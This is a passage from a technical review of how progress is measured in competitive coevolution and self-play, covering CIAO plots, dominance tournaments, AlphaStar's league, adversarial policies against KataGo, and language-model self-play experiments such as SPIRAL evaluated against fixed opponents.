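Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced CIAO ("current individual against ancestral opponents") plots in 1995. After a run, the champion of each generation plays the opposing champions of all earlier generations, and each result becomes a coloured dot in a triangular grid. If progress is steady, every champion beats all earlier opponents and the triangle has a single colour.

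A triangle full of wins can still be misleading, because the early opponents may have been weak. If so, the champion of generation 1 could have beaten them all too, but the plot omits most of those matches. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano addressed this problem in 1998 with the master tournament, in which every champion plays every opposing champion, earlier or later. Researchers can then hold one opponent constant and see whether successive champions do better against it. The cross-checkpoint matrices in a later section apply the same idea to proposers and solvers.

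The number of matches grows with the square of the number of generations, so a run of 500 generations needs 250,000 pairings. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures, built from jointed blocks, that competed for control of a cube. They cut the number of pairings to 2,500 by using only every tenth champion, which also made the grid of results easier to read. If one sampled champion beat an opponent and the next sampled champion lost to it, the population had lost an ability. In one run, the champions of one population had similar patterns of wins and losses from about generation 120 onward, which suggested that evolution had settled on one type of creature and was only fine-tuning it.

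Researchers often reduce a master tournament to the number of opponents each champion beats. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, object that such totals can rank the wrong champion first. If A defeats 499 of 500 opponents and B defeats 498, A ranks higher even if B beats A. The objection doesn't apply to the full table of results, which records who beat whom.

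### The dominance tournament

Stanley and Miikkulainen proposed an alternative, the dominance tournament, in 2002. The first generation's champion is the first dominant strategy. A later champion becomes dominant only if it beats every previous dominant strategy. In their experiments, neural networks steered robots that gathered food to gain energy, and when two robots collided, the one with more energy won. To compare two networks, they ran 288 games, using 144 arrangements of food and letting each network start from both sides, and counted the one with more wins as better.

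This rule keeps cycling from counting as progress. In rock-paper-scissors, if rock is the first dominant strategy, paper becomes the second. Scissors beats paper but loses to rock, so the count stays at two however long the run lasts. The method also requires few games, because a new champion plays only the dominant strategies and stops at its first defeat.

The rule discards most of the information. Miconi and Channon note that an earlier champion outside the sequence might beat the current dominant strategy. The rule can also exclude real improvement, because a champion that beats every opponent except the first dominant strategy never enters the sequence.

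Dominance levels also accumulate by luck. Suppose an independent coin toss decided each comparison. The second level would take two more generations on average, the third another four, and the fourth another eight, so a run of 500 generations would reach about nine levels without any progress. Stanley and Miikkulainen's 13 main runs reached about 15 levels on average, which would take roughly 33,000 generations if coin tosses decided the comparisons. Their networks also won by wider margins the further apart they were in the sequence. The winner had about 50 more wins than its opponent when they were one level apart and about 150 more when they were ten apart. Both results suggest real improvement within the runs.

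### Training against a hall of fame

CIAO plots and tournaments measure a run after it has ended. The hall of fame, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced in 1997, changes the training itself. It stores the best member of every generation, and new members compete against these old champions as well as current opponents. Stanley and Miikkulainen, for example, tested each network against eight randomly chosen old champions and four current ones. Training against past and current opponents in this way resembles fictitious play.

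A hall of fame makes a population less likely to lose its ability to beat old opponents. It also makes a CIAO plot less informative, because the population is now trained partly to beat those opponents. Miconi describes an experiment in which Nolfi and Floreano compared predator and prey robots evolved with and without a hall of fame. The robots evolved with one improved more reliably against the opponents their ancestors had faced, but in some conditions they lost to the robots evolved without one.

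Miconi's explanation is that the hall of fame gradually turns coevolution into training against a fixed target. The tenth champion makes up a tenth of the collection when it enters, but the 500th makes up only 0.2%. Each new opponent therefore has less influence than the one before, and the population may become good at beating a particular set of old rivals.

### Local, historical and global progress

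This result shows that a population can progress against its own past without becoming better in general. *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (Miconi, 2009) argues that researchers had been confusing three kinds of progress. The table combines Miconi's definitions with the measurements that *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) recommends.

| Kind of progress | Better performance against | How to measure it |
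|---|---|---|
| Local | current opponents | matches against opponents from the most recent generations |
| Historical | previous opponents | CIAO plots |
| Global | all possible opponents | matches against opponents from independent runs |

No one can test a player against all possible opponents, so any measure of global progress is an estimate. Nolfi and Pagliuca treat matches against future opponents from the same run as a weaker indication of global progress. Those opponents are new to the player, but they descend from opponents that it or its ancestors faced and may share the same blind spots. Miconi and Channon therefore warn against judging overall skill from any record of a single run, and propose testing the members of one run against those of another.

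Stanley and Miikkulainen had used separate runs in this way to compare methods. They took the top strategy from each run and found the highest dominance level it could beat in other runs. Networks that could add neurons and connections as they evolved got past 91% of the levels on average, while large networks with a fixed structure got past 40%. After 500 generations, the large fixed networks were only about as good as the growing networks had been at generation 24. The fixed networks had also built up dominance levels within their own runs, which shows that level counts from different runs can't be compared directly.

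### Failures in games with numbers

Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack studied failures of coevolution in 2001 using games in which each player is a number or a set of numbers, so the researcher can see a player's true quality directly and compare that quality with the player's fitness. Miconi's thesis describes three problems that Watson and Pollack named.

Loss of gradient occurs when every member of one population beats every member of the other. All the winners then have the same fitness, and so do all the losers, which means selection can't favor any individual over others in its population. The same problem arises for a language model when all its attempts at a question earn the same reward. Miconi never saw this failure with the simulated creatures because their score was a distance, not just a win or a loss. Even if a whole population lost, selection could still favor the creatures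 that lost by less.

Over-specialisation, which Watson and Pollack called "focusing on the wrong thing", occurs when a population exploits one weakness of its current opponents. Suppose each player has one number for attack and another for defence, and the current opponents can be beaten on attack alone. Selection then raises the attack number, while random changes can gradually lower the defence number without reducing fitness. In other experiments, Miconi found that trivial strategies often displaced more sophisticated ones by exploiting opponents' weaknesses in this way.

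Relativism means that populations keep adapting to each other without improving in general. Suppose each player is a pair of numbers. A match compares two players only in the position where their numbers are closer, and the higher number wins. Then (1, 6) beats (4, 5) on the second number, (4, 5) beats (2, 4) on the second number, and (2, 4) beats (1, 6) on the first. Replacing (1, 6) with (2, 4) counts as a win, although the player's total falls from 7 to 6.

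These failures call for different remedies. A graded score helps with loss of gradient but not with relativism. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) addresses cycling and loss of contact by scoring each player partly against a "marker" opponent, which is replaced only when certain conditions are met. The marker makes scores comparable for a while, but replacing it changes the standard of measurement again.

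### Predators and prey over 150,000 generations

Simione and Nolfi tried to produce global progress by discarding changes that helped only against particular opponents. They evolved 80 predator robots and 80 prey robots in simulation. A predator scored more the sooner it touched the prey, and the prey received one minus the predator's score. In each phase of 100 generations, ten robots from one population evolved against ten opponents from the other. The remaining 70 opponents served as a validation set. At the end of the phase, the algorithm ranked the ten evolved robots and the original 80 by their results against all 80 opponents, and kept the best 80. A robot that had improved against its ten training opponents but got worse against the rest was likely to be discarded.

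The validation opponents came from the same run and influenced which robots survived, so they were not an independent test. To measure progress, Simione and Nolfi played robots from different generations against each other. In generation 150,000, the predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The prey scored about 0.75 against predators of their own generation and about 0.9 against predators from generation 10,000. Fitness against opponents of the same generation had stayed fairly stable for most of the run, although both sides had improved a great deal.

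Predators improved significantly against the final generation of prey up to generation 80,000, and prey improved against the final predators up to generation 120,000. An ordinary algorithm that scored all robots against all 80 opponents, without a validation set, showed no historical or global progress. A simplified version that kept the validation step but chose and ranked robots more crudely made progress, so the validation step is the most likely cause of the improvement. The evidence comes from only five runs per method, and these tests still used opponents from the same runs.

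Simione and Nolfi compared the methods by testing robots against opponents from separate runs. Robots evolved with the main method did significantly better against opponents evolved with the other two methods than against opponents evolved with the main method. Simione and Nolfi also note that opponents from another run could serve as a validation set for measuring progress over time, but their cross-run test covered only the final generation.

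Nolfi and Pagliuca extended the comparison to ten runs of each of four methods, giving every run the same amount of simulation. The first method used a hall of fame. The second removed weak opponents from the hall of fame, and the third filled it from ten populations instead of one. The fourth was a version of Simione and Nolfi's method. Each run supplied one champion predator and one champion prey, and all 40 predators then played all 40 prey.

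| Method | Average score of predators | Average score of prey |
|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Hall of fame without weak opponents | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Hall of fame from ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Validation against other opponents | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The ordinary hall of fame came last for both predators and prey, which fits Nolfi and Floreano's earlier finding. All four methods improved over the long term, but only the validation method improved consistently from each phase of the run to the next, while the others sometimes got worse.

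Even the best method produced a predator that did well against most prey but failed against one that moved back and forth, which made the predator spin on the spot. Scores varied widely between opponents for every method, so an average over a few outside opponents can easily miss such a weakness.

### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) brought this line of research to language models. It used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction. Each warrior aims to be the last one running, and it can crash an opponent by overwriting the opponent's code with an invalid instruction. People have written warriors for decades, so researchers have a large supply of outside opponents.

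The method evolves a series of warriors, each meant to beat the earlier ones.

1. The series starts with a warrior written by a person.
2. GPT-4.1 mini, a language model from OpenAI, receives a short manual for the game's programming language and the code of an existing warrior. It rewrites the code to try to improve it.
3. A simulator runs the new warrior together with earlier champions, 20 times from random starting positions, and averages its scores.
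4. An archive sorts warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much of the memory they use. It keeps only the best warrior of each type, and the next one to be rewritten comes from this archive at random. The variety matters, because results became worse when the researchers kept only a single best warrior.
5. At the end of the round, the best warrior becomes the new champion, and the next round begins with all the earlier champions in the archive.

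The score rewards surviving and eliminating opponents. In a battle between two warriors, two points are spread evenly over time, and the warriors still running split them equally. If one crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5.

The programs evolve, but the weights of the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, stay fixed. The model is as good at rewriting warriors in the last round as in the first, so any improvement is in the programs. In R-Zero and Absolute Zero, by contrast, self-play trains the model itself.

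Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 rewriting steps per opponent. Of the human warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of them on average. Most evolved warriors had learned to beat their training opponent and little else, which is local progress without much global progress.

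They then ran many rounds from each of 96 human-written starting warriors. A setting called the history length, K, determined how many previous champions each new warrior had to face. With K = 1, it faced only the latest one, as in the simplest form of self-play. To measure generality, they calculated the share of 317 human-written warriors that each champion beat or tied with. These opponents played no part in scoring the warriors during evolution, so the test comes close to measuring global progress.

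Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length, including K = 1, so in this game even training against only the latest champion produced warriors that did better against outsiders. One evolved warrior, which the paper presents as a strong example, beat 80% of the human warriors and beat or tied 85%.

Kumar and colleagues counted every rock-paper-scissors cycle among three champions and found 77% fewer across all runs with a history length of K = 10 than with K = 1. Ties could account for some of the reduction, since a group of three that includes a tie cannot count as a cycle. Runs with K = 1 had many cycles even though generality was rising, so cycles in a table of results do not rule out genuine progress. They also do not show that a run returned to an earlier strategy.

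Kumar and colleagues also found that separate runs became more alike in behavior. As the rounds went on, each champion's set of scores against the human-written warriors differed less between runs, although the source code stayed as varied as before. Random drift would not be expected to make runs converge, so the result supports the finding of a general trend. The effect was weak, however, and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs.

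Some of the rise in generality may come from additional rewriting rather than from the changing opponents. Each round starts with the champions of earlier rounds, so later warriors have been rewritten more times. The single-round experiment does not control for this, because its warriors had only 1,000 steps and no earlier champions to build on. A long run against one fixed opponent, with the same total number of rewrites, would show how much the new opponents contribute.

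In Digital Red Queen, the weights are fixed and old champions stay available as files, so writing a new champion cannot damage an old one. But when self-play trains a language model, each update changes the same weights that hold its earlier skills, so learning to beat a new opponent can make the model worse against an old one.

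## League training in games and the weaknesses it left

Neural networks that learn games through self-play can also forget how to beat old opponents. League training is one remedy. A league is a growing collection of opponents that includes frozen copies of past agents, so an agent that forgets how to beat an old strategy soon meets it again and loses.

The best-known league produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II. In the game, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player chooses one of three "races", which have different units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the game has a vast range of strategies that beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

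### How AlphaStar's league worked

Twelve agents each started as a copy of a network that had learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, then continued learning at the same time. The agents were of three types, which differed in whom they played and whether they were ever reset to the imitation network.

| Type of agent | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy to the league | When it starts again |
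|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past main agents it can no longer beat or past main exploiters (15%) | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents, or their earlier versions while it is still losing heavily | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Each time it adds a copy |
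| League exploiter (6) | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | With 25% probability each time it adds a copy |

Training repeated the following steps.

1. A coordinating program estimated how often each learning agent beat every player in the league, and used these estimates to choose opponents.
2. The agents played their games, and reinforcement learning updated them according to the results.
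3. When an agent met the condition in the table, a frozen copy joined the league as a new player. The league reached almost 900 players this way.
4. An exploiter that started again from the imitation network was then free to find a different weakness.

Only the main agents have to become good all-round players. A main exploiter needs just one strategy that the main agents can't counter, even if other opponents would easily defeat that strategy. Once a copy of the exploiter is in the league, the main agents keep facing its strategy until they learn to beat it. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

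### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Vinyals and colleagues found it wasteful to choose past players with equal probability, as fictitious play does, because an agent beats many of its old opponents almost every time. Their alternative, prioritised fictitious self-play, chooses each past player with probability proportional to a weight that depends on x, the learning agent's chance of beating that player.

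The default weight, (1−x)^p, favours the hardest opponents, and a larger p favours them more strongly. A second formula, x(1−x), favours opponents close to the agent's own level. The league used it for main exploiters and for struggling main agents, because an agent learns little from opponents that nearly always beat it. The table shows how often an agent would meet each of four past players.

| Agent's win rate against the player | Equal selection | (1−x)^p with p = 1 | (1−x)^p with p = 2 | x(1−x) |
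|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

The weighting matters most when a league contains one rare but effective counter-strategy. If an agent beats 99 past players in 95% of games and one exploiter in only 10%, its average win rate is 94.2%. Learning to beat the exploiter in 95% of games would raise that average by less than one percentage point. Winning one extra game in a hundred against each of the other players would raise it slightly more, so training to maximise the average puts little pressure on the agent to repair the weakness. The exploiter appears in 1% of games when all opponents are equally likely to be selected, but in 77% when they are weighted by (1−x)², where x is the agent's win rate against each opponent.

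Prioritisation can only act on weaknesses that some player in the league already exploits. If no player has found the counter-strategy, the agent's win rates look excellent and the formula can't direct training towards the weakness, so the league also needs exploiters to search for new weaknesses.

### Rating and worst-case performance in the ablations

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league separately in a simplified setting, with one map, one race and shorter training. In one comparison, they trained only main agents and varied how their opponents were chosen. They measured each agent's Elo rating against a set of test agents and its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

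| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | about 70% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half latest version, half prioritised past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Ordinary self-play came within 21 rating points of the best method, which would be expected to win only slightly more than half of the games between them. But self-play's lowest win rate against its own past versions was 46%, compared with 71% for the best method. The ratings alone would not have revealed this forgetting. Agents trained only against past versions remembered their old opponents but were much weaker overall.

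The other comparison added the exploiters one type at a time. Vinyals and colleagues measure exploitability with relative population performance, the result one league can expect against another when both play their equilibrium mixtures.

| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
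| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Exploiters improved both measures, but the rating may overstate their benefit. Of the 57 test agents, 20 were league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, so agents that had trained against league exploiters faced a familiar type of opponent.

In the full run, Vinyals and colleagues looked for cycling by playing all the league's members against each other. They counted a cycle whenever three players beat one another in a circle, each with a win rate of at least 70%. About 3,000,000 cycles involved an exploiter, and about 200 involved only main agents. Some of this difference arises because the league contained many more possible groups of three with an exploiter than without one. But newer main agents also beat older ones consistently, and most of the weight in the equilibrium mixture was on recent players. A league can therefore contain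 many cycles while its main agents improve steadily.

The main agents also improved against 17 held-out strategies, such as attacking early with flying units. Over the same period the main exploiters became less successful, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign of growing robustness. That is plausible, but each main exploiter had only a limited time to learn before starting again, and may have needed longer to beat stronger main agents.

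On the game's official online ladder, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study it and prepare for a rematch. Vinyals and colleagues say these games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

### What a league costs

The twelve agents each trained on 32 of Google's specialised processors for 44 days, or about 17,000 processor-days in all. Each agent also needed 16,000 games running at once. Nine of the twelve were exploiters, so three quarters of this hardware went into finding weaknesses rather than directly into the three agents that DeepMind wanted. The coordinating program also had to estimate results for about 400,000 pairings among 900 players.

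Few other groups had the compute to train a league at AlphaStar's scale. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to follow AlphaStar's design with one main agent and four exploiters. Its system generated game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and consumed it at 1/30.

### OpenAI Five and population-based training

OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, a video game between teams of five, trained against a simpler mixture of opponents with no exploiters. The latest version played itself in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20% (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Over ten months of training, the researchers tracked OpenAI Five's skill with games against amateurs and professionals and with TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates a player's strength from match results. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0 in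 a version of Dota 2 restricted to 17 of the 117 available characters.

Berner and colleagues recognised that one victory would not show whether people could exploit the system, so they let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Those wins include 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, and without them the win rate is 99.0%. The 42 defeats came from 29 teams, so at least one team won more than once, and a single team could have won as many as 14 times. A team with a reliable way to win would therefore have barely changed the overall win rate, and finding one requires results broken down by opponent.

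Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, also uses many networks, but for a different purpose. The networks train in parallel, each with its own settings, such as how large its updates are. From time to time, a network that is doing badly copies the weights and settings of a better one, changes the settings slightly at random, and continues training. Good settings spread without anyone having to restart the run. DeepMind later used the method to train agents for a capture-the-flag video game. In a competitive game, "better" can mean better against the current population, in which case the copying spreads whatever beats the other members at that moment. Copying also makes the population more alike, and nothing in the basic method keeps old strategies as opponents. (Populations of language models come up in the section on controlled experiments.)

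### A weak player that beats a superhuman Go program

The clearest evidence that a very strong self-play agent can be easy to exploit comes from Go, a game in which players place stones on a board and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by self-play without a league. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

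*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could check what KataGo's network would do in any position but could not see the network's weights. It started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against the corrected program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. The second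 adversary also beat the version of KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the adversary's result at that level shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

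The adversary that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. Wang and colleagues present this cycle as evidence against the idea that strong play in games such as Go is mostly transitive. It does not directly contradict the spinning top hypothesis, which concerns cycles among players of similar strength, because the adversary is weak against almost everyone else. But it shows that an agent at the narrow top of the spinning top can still lose to a weak player with the right strategy.

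A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. KataGo is much harder to beat in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, as the Korean reporter 강 (2026) described in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

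### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the improved KataGo, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. One defence alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's usual neural network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each defended program.

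| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program, against a new "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with ring and gift positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
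| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These win rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different amounts of search and differently trained attackers. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recovering. The other attacks in the table all capture a ring of stones.

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of its games against the nine-round program at 4,096 visits.

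The nine-round experiment is especially relevant to self-play because results among its own attackers and defenders looked like steady progress. With at least a little search, each new defender usually beat every earlier attacker, and each new attacker could beat the earlier defenders. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games against the attacks it had trained on. Yet an attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders, and was trained with less than 5% of the final defender's computing power, beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits. In Miconi's terms, the experiment produced historical progress without much global progress.

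The arrangement resembled a small league with one main agent and one exploiter, except that the exploiter always continued from its previous version. All nine attackers used some form of the ring, with differences that a person would find minor but that the defender did not learn to handle. AlphaStar's exploiters restarted from the imitation network to encourage variety. Restarting takes a lot of computing power, though, and even without it the attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much as the defences. Searches that need less computing power may help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which looks, without training an attacker, for situations in which an agent fails.

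Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, since an agent that faces only an equally strong copy of itself has little reason to explore unusual positions. They suggest PSRO and other methods that could discover such attacks during training, but did not test them. Wang and colleagues say that a league such as AlphaStar's "may be more robust" than plain self-play. Neither the Go results nor AlphaStar's ladder games show whether league training prevents such weaknesses.

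### Opponents from outside the pool

A high rating inside a self-play pool does not limit how exploitable an agent is or how badly it can do against opponents unlike those in the pool, because the rating summarises only games between the pool's members. According to KataGo's public training site, its ratings, which rest on about two million games, may be slightly inflated "due to only playing other KataGo nets". The site uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but variety helps only if some network in the pool plays the strategy that exposes the weakness. If none of them tries to capture a ring of stones, more games will make the ratings more precise without revealing that weakness.

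Exploiters provide better evidence, but only of weaknesses. A successful exploiter proves that an agent has a weakness and sets a lower bound on how serious it is. An exploiter may also fail when a weakness exists, because it had too little training or explored the wrong strategies.

An agent can also fail against opponents unlike those it trained with, even when they aren't trying to exploit it. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones to race each other. Four drones that had learned together avoided collisions almost perfectly, because each had settled into a racing line that suited the others. Against copies of itself, each drone completed only about 60% of the course on average before crashing. Drones that had also trained against their own past versions completed about 90% in the same test.

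Geles and colleagues then added drones from other training methods to the pool of past versions. In 64,000 simulated races with mixed opponents, drones trained in this league completed more of the course than those trained by any other method, while drones trained only against past versions completed about 80%. The test somewhat favoured the league, because some opponents came from the same training methods as the drones added to the league. A human champion was a less familiar opponent, but in real races between three league-trained drones and the champion, the drones still completed 92% of the course on average. They did worse when they faced more opponents than in training. The league had trained with four drones, and average completion fell to 56% in simulated races between eight copies of the same drone.

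## Tests against fixed outside opponents

An anchor opponent stays fixed throughout an experiment, so a lasting rise in a learner's win rate against it reflects a change in the learner. Win rates within a self-play run don't guarantee this. *SocialGym* (2026) gives an example from Werewolf, a game in which a few secret werewolves try to outlast the villagers. GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models but only 37% against itself. The 37% also depends on the game's balance and how well the model plays the villagers.

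### What one anchor can measure

An anchor is most informative when games against it are close. The table gives the standard error after 200 games, in percentage points and on the Elo scale.

| True win rate | Standard error of the win rate | Standard error of the rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 points | 25 |
| 80% | 2.8 points | 31 |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 56 |
| 99% | 0.7 points | 123 |

The error in the win rate shrinks near 100%, but the same gain in strength then changes the win rate much less. Going from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of about 400 rating points, the same as going from 50% to 91%, but it adds only about two wins over 200 games. An anchor that the learner beats this often has saturated. A very strong anchor has the opposite problem, because a beginner can improve a great deal before it wins its first game.

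A learner can also do well against a single anchor by exploiting it. Amateurs beat the adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, yet it would look superhuman if KataGo were the only anchor. Training against the anchor makes such exploitation more likely. Selecting the checkpoint that scores best against the anchor is also risky, because the best of many scores usually includes some luck. Playing new games removes the luck, but a checkpoint that exploits the anchor will exploit it again. The final test therefore needs opponents that were not used for training or selection.

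### Choosing a set of anchors

The fixed opponents should differ in style. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested a language model at three points in its training on a repeated game between a hider and a seeker. The model's average payoff as the seeker rose from 29.6 to 34.8 and then 38.3 against an opponent that repeated a choice after winning and changed it after losing, but stayed within two points of zero against four opponents that reason about the other player to different depths. At the last checkpoint, the model also lost on average to GPT-5.4. A researcher who used only the first opponent could wrongly conclude that the model had improved in general. The same mistake is possible in self-play, although this model was not trained that way.

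The anchors should also cover a range of strengths. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that played 1,069 rated matches of an online strategy game against people. The researchers estimated from these matches that the agent would win half the time against an opponent rated 132 (95% interval 120–151). When they used only the 488 matches against opponents rated 90 or above, the interval widened to 108–217, much more than it would have from losing about half the data alone. The matches against weaker opponents had helped fix the slope of the curve relating rating to win rate, although this works only if the assumed curve has the right shape.

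An anchor has to stay fixed in every respect that affects its play. For a language model, this includes its version, its prompt, the randomness of its answers and their maximum length. The rule for illegal moves also matters, because a learner may win many more games just by learning to reply in the required format.

### SPIRAL: level with itself, improving against Gemini

In SPIRAL, a self-play experiment with noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker and a negotiation game, Liu and colleagues measured progress against both earlier versions of the model and fixed outside opponents. Against its own version from 16 training steps earlier, the model won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. These win rates are weak evidence of progress because small differences between them matter and are hard to detect. Winning 51.6% of games against each previous version, over 24 such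 intervals, would imply an 82% win rate against the starting model if the gains accumulated, while a steady 50% would imply no progress. Distinguishing 51% from 50% takes about 10,000 games.

They also tested checkpoints from self-play against Gemini-2.0-Flash, a fixed model from Google.

| Training step | Average win rate | Noughts and crosses | Kuhn Poker | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
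| 128 | 28.5% | 16.7% | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| 256 | 51.8% | 42.9% | 68.8% | 43.8% |
| 384 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 68.8% | 56.3% |
| 400 | 67.4% | 83.3% | 62.5% | 56.3% |

The improvement is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The poker and negotiation figures are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 games and has a standard error of around 12 percentage points. Another table in the paper, apparently for the same final model and opponent, gives an average of 47.1%, up from 18.2% before training.

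Part of the gain probably comes from learning to play legally. At step 0 the average game lasted 1.69 moves, although a win at noughts and crosses takes at least five. The untrained model also did worse against Gemini than a player that chose moves at random, in both noughts and crosses and poker. Liu and colleagues included an instruction-tuned model for comparison. Over six games, three of them new to the self-play model, the instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6% and the self-play model averaged 59.5%. Against Gemini, self-play therefore brought a raw model to about the level that ordinary instruction training reaches.

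A follow-up gives a cleaner estimate of what self-play adds. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate a larger model's games, then applied SPIRAL's self-play. They tested it against a fixed model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 54 game variants it had not trained on. It won 26.7% of best-of-three series before self-play and 33.5% after. Each test had 702 series, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The model still lost a quarter of its board games through illegal moves, either by choosing an occupied square or by exceeding the length limit.

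Li and colleagues also found that, across four models, the share of draws in self-play on SPIRAL's three games rose from 7–13% at the start to 25–31% at the end. A 50% win rate would not show this change. Good players always draw at noughts and crosses, so more draws are compatible with progress. But if every available move leads to a draw, the model can't learn anything from the result.

### Training against fixed opponents

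Liu and colleagues also trained models on Kuhn Poker against fixed opponents. They compared these models with a self-play model by their average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which involves games.

| Opponent during training | Average score on the eight tests |
|---|---|
| No training | 34.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
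| The model itself | 43.4 |

The model trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite won none of its games against that opponent at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384, but its average test score ended slightly below where it started. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit fixed patterns in Gemini's play. The rising win rate alone does not support this, because the self-play model's win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose in much the same way. The test scores are better evidence, but they may also be low because Gemini was too strong at first for the model to learn much, since a model that loses every game gets the same reward each time.

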